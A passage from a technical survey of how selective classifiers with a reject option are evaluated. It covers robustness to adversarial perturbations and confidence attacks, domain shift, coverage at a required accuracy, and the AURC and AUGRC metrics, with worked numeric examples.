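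Rejection may help. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that AutoAttack at 8/255 alters images so heavily that even simple detectors catch nearly all of the altered images. But AutoAttack isn't designed to evade detectors, whereas an attacker who knew about the detector would try to.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, built both a method and a measure around rejection. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right answer on attacked images with high confidence. Theirs, CCAT, teaches it to become less confident as the perturbation grows, so that a threshold can catch the attacked images. They score the result by confidence-thresholded robust error:

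$$\text{RErr}(\tau) = \frac{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon,\; \kappa(x_i+\delta) \geq \tau} \mathbf{1}[f(x_i+\delta) \neq y_i]}{\sum_i \max_{\|\delta\| \leq \epsilon} \mathbf{1}[\kappa(x_i+\delta) \geq \tau]}.$$

The numerator counts images for which some allowed perturbation produces a wrong answer with confidence of at least $\tau$. The denominator counts images for which some allowed perturbation produces any answer with confidence of at least $\tau$. If $\tau$ is zero, the system never rejects, and the measure equals one minus robust accuracy.

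On photographs of house numbers, CCAT had an error of 39.1% for the type of perturbation used in training, against 56.0% for one form of ordinary adversarial training. The gap was much larger for a type not used to train either network, at 29.0% against 99.4%. On CIFAR-10, CCAT did slightly worse on the type used in training, with 68.4% against 62.7%. These figures use the worst result for each image across seven attacks with many restarts. Stutz and colleagues would have reported 23.6% instead of 39.1% for CCAT on house numbers if they had used only the best single attack run.

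### Counting the clean images that the system rejects

A system can avoid all wrong answers by refusing to answer, so any measure that doesn't count rejections as failures needs a safeguard against this. For example, two systems might each receive 100 images, where System 1 rejects some and System 2 rejects all of them.

| | System 1 | System 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images: right answer given | 85 | 0 |
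| Clean images: wrong answer given | 5 | 0 |
| Clean images: rejected | 10 | 100 |
| Images with an accepted wrong answer under some allowed perturbation | 30 | 0 |
| Images with any accepted answer under some allowed perturbation | 95 | 0 |
| Confidence-thresholded robust error | 31.6% | 0/0 |

System 2 has no silent failures under any attack. Its robust error is undefined, but it would be 0/1, a perfect score, if the system accepted one easy image and classified it correctly under every attack.

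*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) closes the loophole by requiring the system to label the clean version of each image correctly and to either reject or correctly label every perturbed version. Suppose the 30 vulnerable images in System 1's column are the 5 it already got wrong, 5 of those it rejected and 20 that it got right. System 1 then fails on 35 of the 100 images, which are the 5 it got wrong, all 10 it rejected and the 20 vulnerable ones it got right. System 2 fails on all 100.

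There are other safeguards against a system that scores well by rejecting too much. Stutz and colleagues first set the threshold on clean images, so that the system accepts 99% of those it classifies correctly. *GAT* (2019) counts every rejected perturbed image as properly handled, but separately reports accuracy on clean images, where a rejection doesn't count as correct. *ATRO* (2020) applies a fixed penalty to each rejection and notes that if the penalty is zero, the system can reject all data.

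Tramèr's rule still doesn't count rejecting a perturbed image as a failure, however small the perturbation. Chen, Raghuram and colleagues object in *Stratified Adversarial Robustness with Rejection* (2023) that a self-driving car that rejects a barely altered speed limit sign may need a human to step in. Their measure has a parameter $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. Wrong answers and rejections both count as failures for perturbations up to $\alpha\epsilon$, but only accepted wrong answers count for larger ones, up to $\epsilon$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ gives plain robust error, and $\alpha = 0$ gives Tramèr's version.

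CCAT does poorly on this measure. On CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its error was 72.3% at $\alpha = 0$ and 100% at $\alpha = 0.05$. So at $\alpha = 0.05$, whenever an attacker couldn't get a wrong answer accepted, changing each color value by less than half a step was enough to force a rejection. Even at $\alpha = 0$, CCAT did worse than ordinary adversarial training with a confidence threshold, which had an error of 50.0%. Chen and colleagues attribute this to their stronger attacks. Their own method, CPR, rejects an image if the classifier's answer changes on a slightly altered copy. Its best version had an error of 42.9% at both values of $\alpha$.

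The complaint in *Trust, or Don't Predict* is fair about plain failure rates, but measures that account for rejection have existed since at least 2019. They haven't become standard. RobustBench's leaderboard has no column for rejection or confidence, and Bunzel's 2026 comparison uses only clean and robust accuracy. Croce and colleagues' rules exclude CPR from the leaderboard because it runs an optimization for each input. *Towards Calibrated Losses for Adversarial Robust Reject Option Classification* (2024) continues the theoretical work by studying which training losses suit two-class classifiers that may reject under attack.

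### Attacking the confidence and leaving the answer alone

An attacker can also target the confidence that the defender relies on, as Galil and El-Yaniv (2021) showed in *Disrupting Deep Uncertainty Estimation Without Harming Accuracy*. Their attack, ACE, leaves the classifier's answers unchanged but makes it less confident when it is right and more confident when it is wrong.

The attack on EfficientNetB0, an ImageNet classifier with 77.67% accuracy, changed color values by at most 0.5% of their range, about a third of the budget that RobustBench allows on ImageNet. Accuracy did not change, but after the attack almost all of the 20% most confident answers were wrong. AURC, the average selective risk, rose from 6.9% to 55.3%. When the attacker could see only the network's answers and had to compute the changes using other networks, AURC still rose to 18.5%.

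SelectiveNet, a network that learns when to abstain, fared no better. One version, trained on CIFAR-10, answered on 77.8% of images with a selective risk of 0.67%. Under attack, with coverage held at that level, its selective risk was 8.29%. The maximum was 8.30% (6.46/77.8), which would occur if all the network's errors, 6.46% of all images, were among the accepted answers.

Standard adversarial training gave little protection against ACE. Galil and El-Yaniv acknowledge that the attack has a practical weakness, since the attacker has to know which answers are right. A second accurate model might let the attacker judge this well enough.

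Models A and B show how such an attack affects the different measures. Suppose the attacker can raise or lower each confidence by up to 0.12 but can't change any answers. Robust accuracy is then the same as ordinary accuracy, 0.8 for both models. But if the attacker lowers the confidence of right answers and raises that of wrong ones, each model gives only one answer at a threshold of 0.90, and it is wrong. Model A's is the error that had a confidence of 0.99, and Model B's is the error whose confidence rises from 0.80 to 0.92. Selective risk rises from 1/3 to 1 for Model A and from 0 to 1 for Model B.

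Confidence-thresholded robust error is only 1/5 for both models. Its denominator includes all five inputs whose confidence the attacker could raise to 0.90 or above, although a sensible attacker would lower the confidence of correct answers. For Model A, the measured error falls from 1/3 to 1/5 under attack. The measure can therefore badly understate the selective risk that users would face.

### Why very good detectors are suspicious

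Researchers turned to detecting adversarial examples because classifying them correctly had proved hard. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (Carlini and Wagner, 2017) reviewed ten detection methods and concluded that detection was much harder than people had thought. Tramèr later proved that anyone with a detector that is robust at a budget of $\epsilon$ can build a classifier that is just as robust at $\epsilon/2$.

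The proof starts with a clean image $x$ that the detector handles robustly and a perturbed version $\hat{x}$ within $\epsilon/2$ of it. If the detector accepts $\hat{x}$, the new classifier uses the detector's label. If not, it searches within $\epsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for an image that the detector does accept, and uses that image's label. The search always succeeds, because $x$ itself is in that range and the detector accepts it. Any image it finds is within $\epsilon/2 + \epsilon/2 = \epsilon$ of $x$, where a robust detector correctly labels every image it accepts, so the new classifier's label is correct.

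The search would take far too long to be practical for a deep network, but it needs no extra training data. Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power. If so, a claim to detect attacks at 8/255 should be as surprising as a claim to classify correctly at 4/255. Tramèr admits that this step rests on current evidence and is not proved.

He applied the test to 14 published detectors, and for 12 of them the reported results implied a classifier far more robust than any then known. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis distance, which is also used for out-of-distribution detection. Its reported results on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 20/255 implied a classifier with a robust accuracy of at least 81% at 10/255, when the best known classifier had 59%. Stutz and colleagues had already attacked this detector with a budget of only about 8/255 and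 found a confidence-thresholded robust error of 94.1%.

Most of the 14 papers had tested their detectors only against fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Certified results, which hold against every attack, fit Tramèr's argument well. A certified detector had 37% robust accuracy at a perturbation budget of 8/255, and a certified classifier had 39% at 4/255. On this evidence, the option to reject lets a model withstand roughly twice the perturbation budget at similar robust accuracy, which is useful but far less than many detection papers had reported.

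Tramèr left out papers that gave only an AUROC, because he could not derive a useful bound on robust error from it. Stutz and colleagues also avoid AUROC. It averages over thresholds that nobody would use, such as those that reject a large share of correctly classified clean images.

### Adversarial AUROC

AUROC is still common in work on out-of-distribution detectors under attack. Karunanayake, Gunawardena and colleagues (2024) explain in *Out-of-Distribution Data* that these attackers try to make the detector misclassify unfamiliar inputs as familiar, or the reverse, rather than change the classifier's answer.

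*Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) defines a worst-case AUROC, in which the attacker may perturb each unfamiliar input $z$ to make its confidence as high as possible:

$$P\Big(\kappa(x) > \max_{\|z'-z\| \leq \epsilon} \kappa(z')\Big), \quad x \text{ familiar},\ z \text{ unfamiliar}.$$

Nobody can compute the maximum confidence exactly for a deep network, but attacks and proofs can bound the resulting AUROC from both sides. An attack finds a high confidence, though perhaps not the highest, so it gives an upper bound called the adversarial AUROC. A proof that confidence can't exceed a certain level gives a lower bound called the guaranteed AUROC.

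The ProoD paper trained classifiers on photographs of animals and tested them on photographs of aircraft. With outlier exposure, AUROC was 99.7% on clean images but 0.4% on adversarial ones. ProoD, the paper's own method, had an AUROC of 99.8% on clean images and a worst-case AUROC between 67.4% and 67.9%. Most detectors have no proven lower bound, so their guaranteed AUROC is zero and their worst-case AUROC can only be estimated by attacking them. *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (2020) warns that some of its adversarial figures may still be too high, despite considerable effort on the attacks.

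Some tougher tests let the attacker perturb the familiar inputs as well. Mirzaei and Mathis (2024), in *Adversarially Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Lyapunov-Stabilized Embeddings*, did this at 8/255 and found that no earlier detector did better than chance. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar one, their method raised adversarial AUROC from 37.8% to 80.1%, though the 80.1% is only an upper bound.

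Even in the small example, it matters which inputs the attacker perturbs. Suppose Models A and B receive the five unfamiliar inputs from the out-of-distribution example, and the attacker can still move confidences by 0.12. For both models, AUROC falls from 0.82 to 0.62 if the attacker only raises confidence on the unfamiliar inputs, and to 0.42 if the attacker also lowers confidence on the familiar ones.

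### What plain robust accuracy guarantees

Since attackers can manipulate confidence, there is something to be said for a measure that ignores it. A silent failure under attack requires a perturbation that leaves the classifier with a wrong answer, and robust accuracy already counts every such image as lost. At any threshold, then, and whatever the attacker does to the confidences,

$$\text{generalized risk under attack} \leq 1 - \text{robust accuracy}.$$

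SelectiveNet shows why such a ceiling is useful. ACE raised its generalized risk from 0.5% to 6.4%, almost exactly the share of images that the network already misclassified. A user who had trusted the confidence score would have met about twelve times as many silent failures as expected, an increase they could have prepared for by planning for all of the network's errors.

The guarantee holds for true robust accuracy, but a benchmark gives only an upper bound on that accuracy. It also doesn't limit selective risk, which can reach 100% if the attacker causes every correct answer to be rejected. The ceiling it sets is also high, at 26.3% for the top CIFAR-10 model, which is little use to anyone who adopted abstention to keep errors below 1%. Chen and colleagues' curve of error against $\alpha$ would serve such a user better, because it includes plain robust error at one end and shows how much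 of the improvement at the other end depends on rejecting images that the attacker has barely changed.

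## Domain adaptation: accuracy on the new domain and coverage at a required accuracy

Inputs can also change without an attacker. A hospital may replace its scanners, or a company may start using a chatbot in another country. The data a model was trained on are its source domain, and the data it is used on are its target domain.

The source and target domains can differ in several ways. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $p(x)$ changes, but the distribution of labels for a given input, $p(y \mid x)$, stays the same. Under label shift, the class frequencies $p(y)$ change, but the distribution of inputs within each class, $p(x \mid y)$, stays the same. A flu epidemic is a label shift, because more patients have the disease but its symptoms are the same. Domain adaptation methods use information about the target domain, such as unlabeled inputs or a few labeled ones, to improve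 the model's performance there.

The main metric in domain adaptation is usually target accuracy, the share of all target inputs that the model gets right. Carvalho, Torcinovich and colleagues (2025) note in *Rethinking Robustness in Machine Learning* that accuracy on unseen domains remains the fundamental metric even as benchmarks become harder and more realistic. This suits the field's aim of building a better classifier for the target. *Trust, or Don't Predict* lists domain shift among the fields that rely on AUROC or failure rates, and target accuracy is one minus a failure rate. Like plain robust accuracy, target accuracy does not depend on confidence.

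### A threshold from the source domain

Suppose two classifiers perform identically on 1,000 source inputs, and an engineer sets each one's threshold to give a selective risk of 5%. Both then receive 1,000 target inputs.

| | Source, either classifier | Target, Classifier 1 | Target, Classifier 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given | 800 | 600 | 800 |
| Wrong answers given | 40 | 30 | 200 |
| Wrong answers withheld | 60 | 270 | 100 |
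| Accuracy | 90% | 70% | 70% |
| Coverage | 80% | 60% | 80% |
| Selective risk | 5% | 5% | 25% |

The two classifiers have the same target accuracy, but Classifier 1 withholds nearly all of its new errors, while a quarter of the answers Classifier 2 gives are wrong.

Selective risk can rise on the target domain even if no kind of input becomes harder. Suppose a classifier's accepted answers are wrong 2% of the time on sharp photographs and 32% of the time on blurred ones. If 90% of the accepted photographs are sharp, selective risk is 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 32% = 5%. If only half are sharp on the target domain, selective risk is 17%.

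Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, saw this happen with language models. They set thresholds by conformal risk control, which uses labeled calibration data to keep selective risk below a chosen level with high probability, provided that new data resemble the calibration data. When they moderately changed the mix of question groups, the risk within a group exceeded that level in up to 47% of trials. When they gave each group its own threshold, this never happened in 500 trials on one set of questions for two of the three models tested, but coverage was 22 to 37 percentage points lower. On a second set, one of those two models abstained on every question.

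Thresholds do sometimes transfer. In *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026), a model that saw 18 frames of each video had a selective risk of 9.4% at a threshold of 0.706. With only 6 frames, the risk at nearly the same threshold was 9.3%, but coverage fell from 63.7% to 53.7%. The samples were small, with only 15 to 18 wrong answers in each. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) set thresholds for long factual answers on one benchmark and tested them on another, and the risk stayed broadly in line with its targets. An operator can't predict from target accuracy whether a threshold will transfer.

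### Groups that gain less from abstention

A change in the mix of inputs matters more if abstention helps some groups much less than others. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) studies five data sets in which a misleading clue often accompanies the right answer. In chest X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around a lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube instead. It then tends to miss patients who have the fluid but no tube, and these patients may not have been diagnosed yet.

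Average accuracy rose on all five data sets as the models abstained more. On MultiNLI, where models judge whether one sentence follows from another, lowering coverage from 100% to 50% raised accuracy from 65% to 75% in the worst group and from 77% to 95% in the second worst. The worst group's error rate was therefore about one and a half times the second worst's at full coverage and five times at 50%. On CelebA, a set of face photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell.

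Jones and colleagues explain the fall by giving each answer a signed confidence, positive if the answer is right and negative if it is wrong. Suppose a group's signed confidences follow a normal distribution with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. Without a threshold, 31% of the group's answers are right. With a threshold of 1, the system gives only the 6.7% of answers above 1, which are right, and the 30.9% below −1, which are wrong, so accuracy drops to 18%. If the mean were +0.5, the same threshold would raise accuracy from 69% to 82%. For symmetric distributions of this general shape, they prove that abstention raises a group's accuracy if it starts above 50% and lowers it if it starts below.

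Training the model to minimize its loss on the worst group largely solved the problem, and accuracy then rose in every group as coverage fell. But this method needs group labels during training, which developers don't always have.

### Coverage at a required accuracy

One way to bring confidence into the evaluation is to fix the accuracy that users need and measure how many inputs the system can answer:

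$$\text{coverage at accuracy } r = \max_\tau \{\text{coverage}(\tau) : \text{selective accuracy}(\tau) \geq r\}.$$

For Models A and B, coverage depends heavily on the required accuracy $r$. At 80%, both models can answer all ten questions. At 85%, Model A can answer nine, because eight of its nine most confident answers are right, while Model B can answer only four. At 90%, Model B can still answer four, but Model A can't answer any, because its most confident answer is wrong and any threshold that allows an answer includes that one.

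*Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (Kamath, Jia and Liang, 2020) used this measure on a mixture of domains. The model was a version of BERT, a language model, trained on SQuAD to answer questions by picking out a phrase in a Wikipedia passage. Each test combined 4,000 SQuAD questions with 4,000 from another data set, such as trivia questions or questions about news articles. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, compared with 40% to 48% for four of the five other data sets and 18% for the fifth. Rejecting every question from outside SQuAD would therefore have discarded many right answers.

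The model's own probabilities predicted correctness poorly on this mixture. When it gave an answer a probability of 0.6, it was right about 80% of the time on SQuAD but only 45% of the time on the other data, so a single threshold rejected too few of the unfamiliar questions.

To remedy this, Kamath and colleagues trained a separate calibrator to predict whether the question-answering model was right. The calibrator was a random forest, which averages many decision trees, and it used the model's five highest probabilities and the lengths of the passage and the answer as inputs. They trained it on 1,600 SQuAD questions that the model had not seen and 1,600 questions from another, "known" domain, which was always different from the test domain. The table gives averages over all 20 pairs of known and test domains.

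| Confidence score | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
| Own probability, with the known domain added to the model's training | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Calibrator trained on SQuAD and the known domain | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the original model's answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

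Passage length helped the calibrator, probably because it differs so much between domains. Without it, the best calibrator's coverage at 80% accuracy fell to 51.7%. When the test questions all came from one domain, the calibrator had almost no advantage over the model's own probability. If developers had examples from the test domain, adding them to the model's training data worked better than using them to train a calibrator.

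The marking also inflated the measured risk. In a sample of confident "errors" from one pair of domains, 62% were acceptable alternative answers or slightly different phrases.

### Choosing the threshold in advance

Coverage at 80% accuracy is calculated using the best threshold for the test questions, which a developer would not know beforehand. Much later work therefore tries to set the threshold in advance and guarantee a limit on the selective risk in the target domain.

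Under covariate shift, this is possible in principle without any target labels. *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* (2026) weights each labeled source example by how much more common such inputs are in the target domain. In the photograph example, each accepted blurred photograph would count nine times as much as a sharp one, and the weighted risk on the source would be (0.9 × 2% + 0.9 × 32%)/1.8 = 17%, the correct figure for the target. The method requires that the weights be accurate and that the relation between inputs and answers be the same in both domains.

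*Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that certifies a system only if it can guarantee both a maximum risk and a minimum coverage, so that the system cannot meet its risk target by abstaining on almost everything. In 1,024 simulated settings, the method certified 583 when it knew the exact weights but only 8 when it had to estimate them. None of these certificates was wrong. A simpler method that treated its estimates as exact gave guarantees that failed in 662 settings.

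The method of Liu and colleagues issued no certificate for a shift from SQuAD to NewsQA, one of the data sets that Kamath and colleagues had used. Liu and colleagues' later analysis suggested that the system could not have reached the required coverage at any of the risk levels they tried. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) has a similar goal over a series of shifts, but allows a batch of labeled target data after each one.

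### The selective classification gap

A well-chosen threshold still can't help much if the confidence score puts answers in the wrong order. Rabanser and Papernot measure the damage by comparing a classifier with a perfect ranking of its own answers. If its accuracy on all inputs is $a$, a perfect ranking has a selective accuracy of 1 up to a coverage of $a$, and $a/c$ at any higher coverage $c$. The selective classification gap is

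$$\Delta(c) = \min(1, a/c) - \text{selective accuracy at coverage } c.$$

At a coverage of 0.3, the gap is 1/3 for Model A and zero for Model B. At 0.9, it is zero for Model A and 1/9 for Model B.

Rabanser and Papernot show that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

| Term | Where it comes from | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes noise | Inputs that don't determine the right answer | Cleaner or repeated labels |
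| Approximation | A model too simple for the task | A larger model |
| Ranking | Confidence that orders answers badly | A better confidence score |
| Statistical noise | A finite sample of data | More validation data |
| Training error and shift | Imperfect training, or a target unlike the source | Domain adaptation, reweighting |

They bound the part due to shift by a distance between the two domains, defined as the largest difference between the domains in the average value of any function in a given class. In their experiments, the gap grew as they corrupted images more heavily, and moving to tissue slides from a different hospital also contributed to it. Since the sum is only an upper bound, a developer can't use it to work out what share of an observed gap is due to shift. The terms also affect one another. For example, a larger model often ranks its answers better too.

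The question-answering results show why order-preserving recalibration can't repair a ranking. If two answers both have a probability of 0.6, any such method gives them the same new number, although the SQuAD answer has an 80% chance of being right and the other a 45% chance. Separating them requires more information, such as passage length. Averaging five independently trained networks does change the order, and Rabanser and Papernot found that it narrowed the gap the most on photographs in 100 classes.

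### Scores based on margins

Liang, Peng and Sun (2024), in *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts*, extend selective risk and coverage to whatever mixture of inputs a system meets in use. The mixture may include familiar inputs, covariate-shifted ones and inputs from unseen classes. (They call this last case "label shift", which differs from the usual meaning given above.)

They also propose new confidence scores. The simplest, the confidence margin, is the highest raw class score minus the second highest. Temperature scaling can change the softmax ranking, but it never changes the margin ranking. For example, the two inputs that swapped places in the first section have margins of 1 and 1.5, so the second ranks higher at any temperature. A second version first divides each class's score by the length of its weight vector, and it performed about as well.

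The table gives the average selective risk over coverages up to 10%, for the image classifier EVA.

| Test images | Largest softmax output | Confidence margin |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 3.20% | 0.16% |
| ImageNet and corrupted versions | 4.52% | 0.24% |
| ImageNet and unseen classes | 13.1% | 1.04% |
| All three | 5.21% | 0.34% |

These gains are large, but they probably have little to do with shift, because the softmax score was already far worse than the margin on ordinary ImageNet images. On wildlife photographs that included new locations, softmax was slightly better than the margin, at 1.38% against 1.84%, and on product reviews that included new users the two were almost equal. The result in the last row also depends on the share of images from unseen classes, which was less than 2%. Scores designed for out-of-distribution detection mostly did badly, much as FD-Shifts had found.

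Liang, Peng and Sun measure risk directly on the test sets and leave the choice of threshold to future work. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) later reported even better trade-offs under shift, using scores based on likelihood ratios, which compare how probable the data are under two hypotheses.

### Measuring robustness from confidences

Carvalho and colleagues want to replace accuracy with a measure that uses confidences but no labels. Their posterior agreement compares a classifier's probabilities for an original input $x_i'$ with those for a shifted version $x_i''$:

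$$\text{PA} = \max_{\beta \geq 0} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\Big(K \sum_{j=1}^{K} p_\beta(j \mid x_i')\, p_\beta(j \mid x_i'')\Big).$$

Here $K$ is the number of classes, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $p_\beta$ is the softmax output after multiplying the raw scores by $\beta$. If the classifier gives the same answer to both versions of every input, the best $\beta$ is very large and PA reaches its maximum, $\log K$. If the two answers never match, the best $\beta$ is near zero, and so is PA.

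PA can be useful for choosing between versions of a model. In tests on altered images of handwritten digits, choosing by PA usually gave higher target accuracy than choosing by validation accuracy, by 16.6 percentage points in the best case. But PA doesn't measure correctness and isn't meant to. A classifier that gives every input the same answer has the maximum PA, even if that answer is always wrong. For someone deciding whether to trust an accepted answer, leaving out correctness is worse than leaving out confidence.

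### The case for target accuracy

Target accuracy requires no confidence score or threshold tuning, so it can be used to compare any two systems, including those that return only a label. It also limits coverage, since coverage at a required accuracy $r$ can never exceed target accuracy divided by $r$. Classifier 1 and Classifier 2 both have a target accuracy of 70%, so neither could answer more than 74% of inputs at a selective risk of 5% ($r = 0.95$), whatever its confidence score.

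The strongest evidence for it comes from *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* (Cattelan and Silva, 2023), which tested 84 ImageNet classifiers. For each input, its method centers the raw scores, divides them by a measure of their overall size and uses the largest result as the confidence. Because the divisor differs between inputs, this can change how answers rank by confidence. EfficientNet-V2-XL could not exceed 95% selective accuracy at any coverage with its softmax score, but it reached 98% at 55.3% coverage with the new score. After this kind of repair, a classifier's accuracy almost entirely determined its selective performance, and the results were consistent under distribution shift.

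If that holds generally, it is reasonable to choose between systems by target accuracy and repair their confidence scores afterwards. But the operator still has a threshold from the source domain and doesn't know what risk it will give on the target domain. Researchers who report target accuracy already have the labels they need to also report coverage and selective risk on the target at a threshold fixed on the source.

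## From the area under the risk-coverage curve to AUGRC

Selective risk measures a system's performance at a single confidence threshold. A researcher who proposes a new confidence score usually doesn't know which thresholds people will use with it, so papers tend to average selective risk over all of them. The usual average is the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC). In 2024, Traub and colleagues proposed a different area, AUGRC, because they think AURC gives very confident errors far too much weight.

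### Building the curve

To draw a risk-coverage curve, we sort the test inputs from the most confident answer to the least. We compute the selective risk with only the first answer accepted, then with the first two, and so on until the system answers everything. The table lists these risks for Models A and B, along with the generalized risk, whose denominator is all ten inputs at every step.

| Coverage | Selective risk, A | Selective risk, B | Generalized risk, A | Generalized risk, B |
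|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

With $n$ test inputs, AURC is the mean of the $n$ selective risks:

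$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \frac{\text{errors among the } k \text{ most confident answers}}{k}.$$

AURC is 0.303 for Model A and 0.149 for Model B (lower is better), so it separates two models that tie on accuracy and failure AUROC.

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) introduced the measure in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, complaining that there was no agreed way to compare confidence scores. In their example, a network trained on CIFAR-100 misclassified about 29% of all images, and about 6% of the half it was most confident about.

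Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors, because selective risk rises once coverage exceeds accuracy. With an overall error rate of $r$, the area is approximately

$$\text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}} \approx r + (1-r)\ln(1-r),$$

or 0.048 for the CIFAR-100 network. Geifman and colleagues subtract this from AURC and call the remainder excess AURC. For Models A and B the best possible AURC, computed exactly, is 0.031, so their excess AURC is 0.272 and 0.118.

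Excess AURC should allow comparisons between classifiers of different accuracy, but it doesn't quite manage it. A score that orders answers at random has an expected AURC of $r$, so its excess is about $-(1-r)\ln(1-r)$. That is 0.179 for a classifier with 80% accuracy and 0.049 for one with 95%, although the two scores are equally useless. Relative AURC corrects this by dividing by the distance between a random score and a perfect one:

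$$\text{relative AURC} = \frac{\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}{\text{AURC}_{\text{random}} - \text{AURC}_{\text{perfect}}}.$$

Relative AURC rescales AURC so that a perfect confidence score gets 0 and a random one gets 1 on average. Cattelan and Silva proposed such a rescaling in 2023, called normalized AURC. Model A's relative AURC is 1.61, much worse than random, and Model B's is 0.70, somewhat better than random. Both models' rankings are exactly as good as chance when measured by failure AUROC.

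### How much one error adds to AURC

The difference arises because AURC weights errors by their position in the ranking. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025) derived the weights in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* by changing the order of the sum. They counted the coverages at which each error contributes to the risk, rather than the errors at each coverage.

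Let $G$ be an answer's confidence percentile, meaning the share of all answers whose confidence is no higher. In a large population, the system accepts this answer whenever coverage $c$ is at least $1-G$. Selective risk divides by coverage, so at coverage $c$ an accepted error counts $1/c$ times as much as it does in the overall error rate. Adding this up over all the coverages at which the system accepts the answer gives its weight:

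$$\int_{1-G}^{1} \frac{dc}{c} = -\ln(1-G), \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln(1-G)\cdot e\big],$$

where $e$ is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. The weights average exactly 1. AURC is therefore the ordinary error rate with weight moved from unconfident errors to confident ones, and the weight has no upper limit as $G$ approaches 1.

On a test set of $n$ inputs, the answer with the $t$-th highest confidence has a weight of $1/t + 1/(t+1) + \dots + 1/n$. The most confident answer has a weight of 2.93 with ten inputs and 9.79 with 10,000. Model A's error at confidence 0.99 adds 0.293 to its AURC of 0.303, and its error at 0.55 adds 0.01. Model B's errors add 0.085 and 0.065.

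AURC is thus already a form of confidence-weighted correctness, but each answer's weight depends only on its confidence rank. If a model's most confident answer is wrong, AURC increases by the same amount whether the stated confidence was 0.99 or 0.60.

### AUGRC

Traub and colleagues accept selective risk as the right measure at a fixed threshold but object to averaging it over thresholds. At low coverage the system answers very few inputs, so a single error can change selective risk greatly. They instead average generalized risk, the rate of silent failures among all inputs, over coverages, and call the result AUGRC.

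They also set out five requirements for any measure that covers all thresholds:

| Requirement | What it demands | AURC | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task alignment | The value depends on both the classifier's accuracy and the ranking of its answers | Yes | No |
| Monotonicity | Improving accuracy or ranking, with the other fixed, improves the value | No | No |
| Ranking interpretability | The ranking part has a simple meaning, such as a count of pairs in the wrong order | No | Yes |
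| Flexible confidence | Any confidence score will do, including one from outside the classifier | Yes | Yes |
| Flexible error | Errors can be graded and not just right or wrong | With reservations | No |

Proper scoring rules such as the Brier score fail too, because they also depend on calibration and need probabilities. AUGRC meets all five.

The weight of an error in AUGRC is easy to derive. An error at rank $t$ of $n$ is among the accepted answers at $n-t+1$ of the $n$ coverages, and adds $1/n$ to generalized risk each time. Averaged over the $n$ coverages, its contribution is

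$$\frac{n-t+1}{n^2}.$$

(The appendix to the AUGRC paper has $n-t-1$ in the numerator. This must be a misprint, since it would make the least confident error's contribution negative.) In a large population the weight is $G$. The next table compares the weights, with AUGRC's doubled so that both sets average 1.

| Error's confidence percentile | Weight in AURC | Weight in AUGRC, doubled |
|---|---|---|
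| 10% | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 0.69 | 1.00 |
| 90% | 2.30 | 1.80 |
| 99% | 4.61 | 1.98 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 2.00 |

The most confident tenth of answers has 33% of the total weight in AURC and 19% in AUGRC. In AUGRC, an error counts at most twice as much as one in the middle of the ranking.

The contributions are 10/100 and 1/100 for Model A, and 6/100 and 5/100 for Model B. Both models have an AUGRC of 0.11, so the measure does not separate them.

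The tie is no accident, because accuracy and failure AUROC together determine AUGRC:

$$\text{AUGRC} = (1-\text{AUROC})\cdot\text{acc}\cdot(1-\text{acc}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-\text{acc})^2.$$

With an accuracy of 0.8 and an AUROC of 0.5, the formula gives 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.10, not 0.11. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) attributes the difference to how the area is calculated. Summing the risk at the end of each step, as in the table for Models A and B, adds $1/(2n^2)$ per error compared with joining the points by straight lines. The excess is 0.01 for two errors among ten answers and negligible for a test set of thousands.

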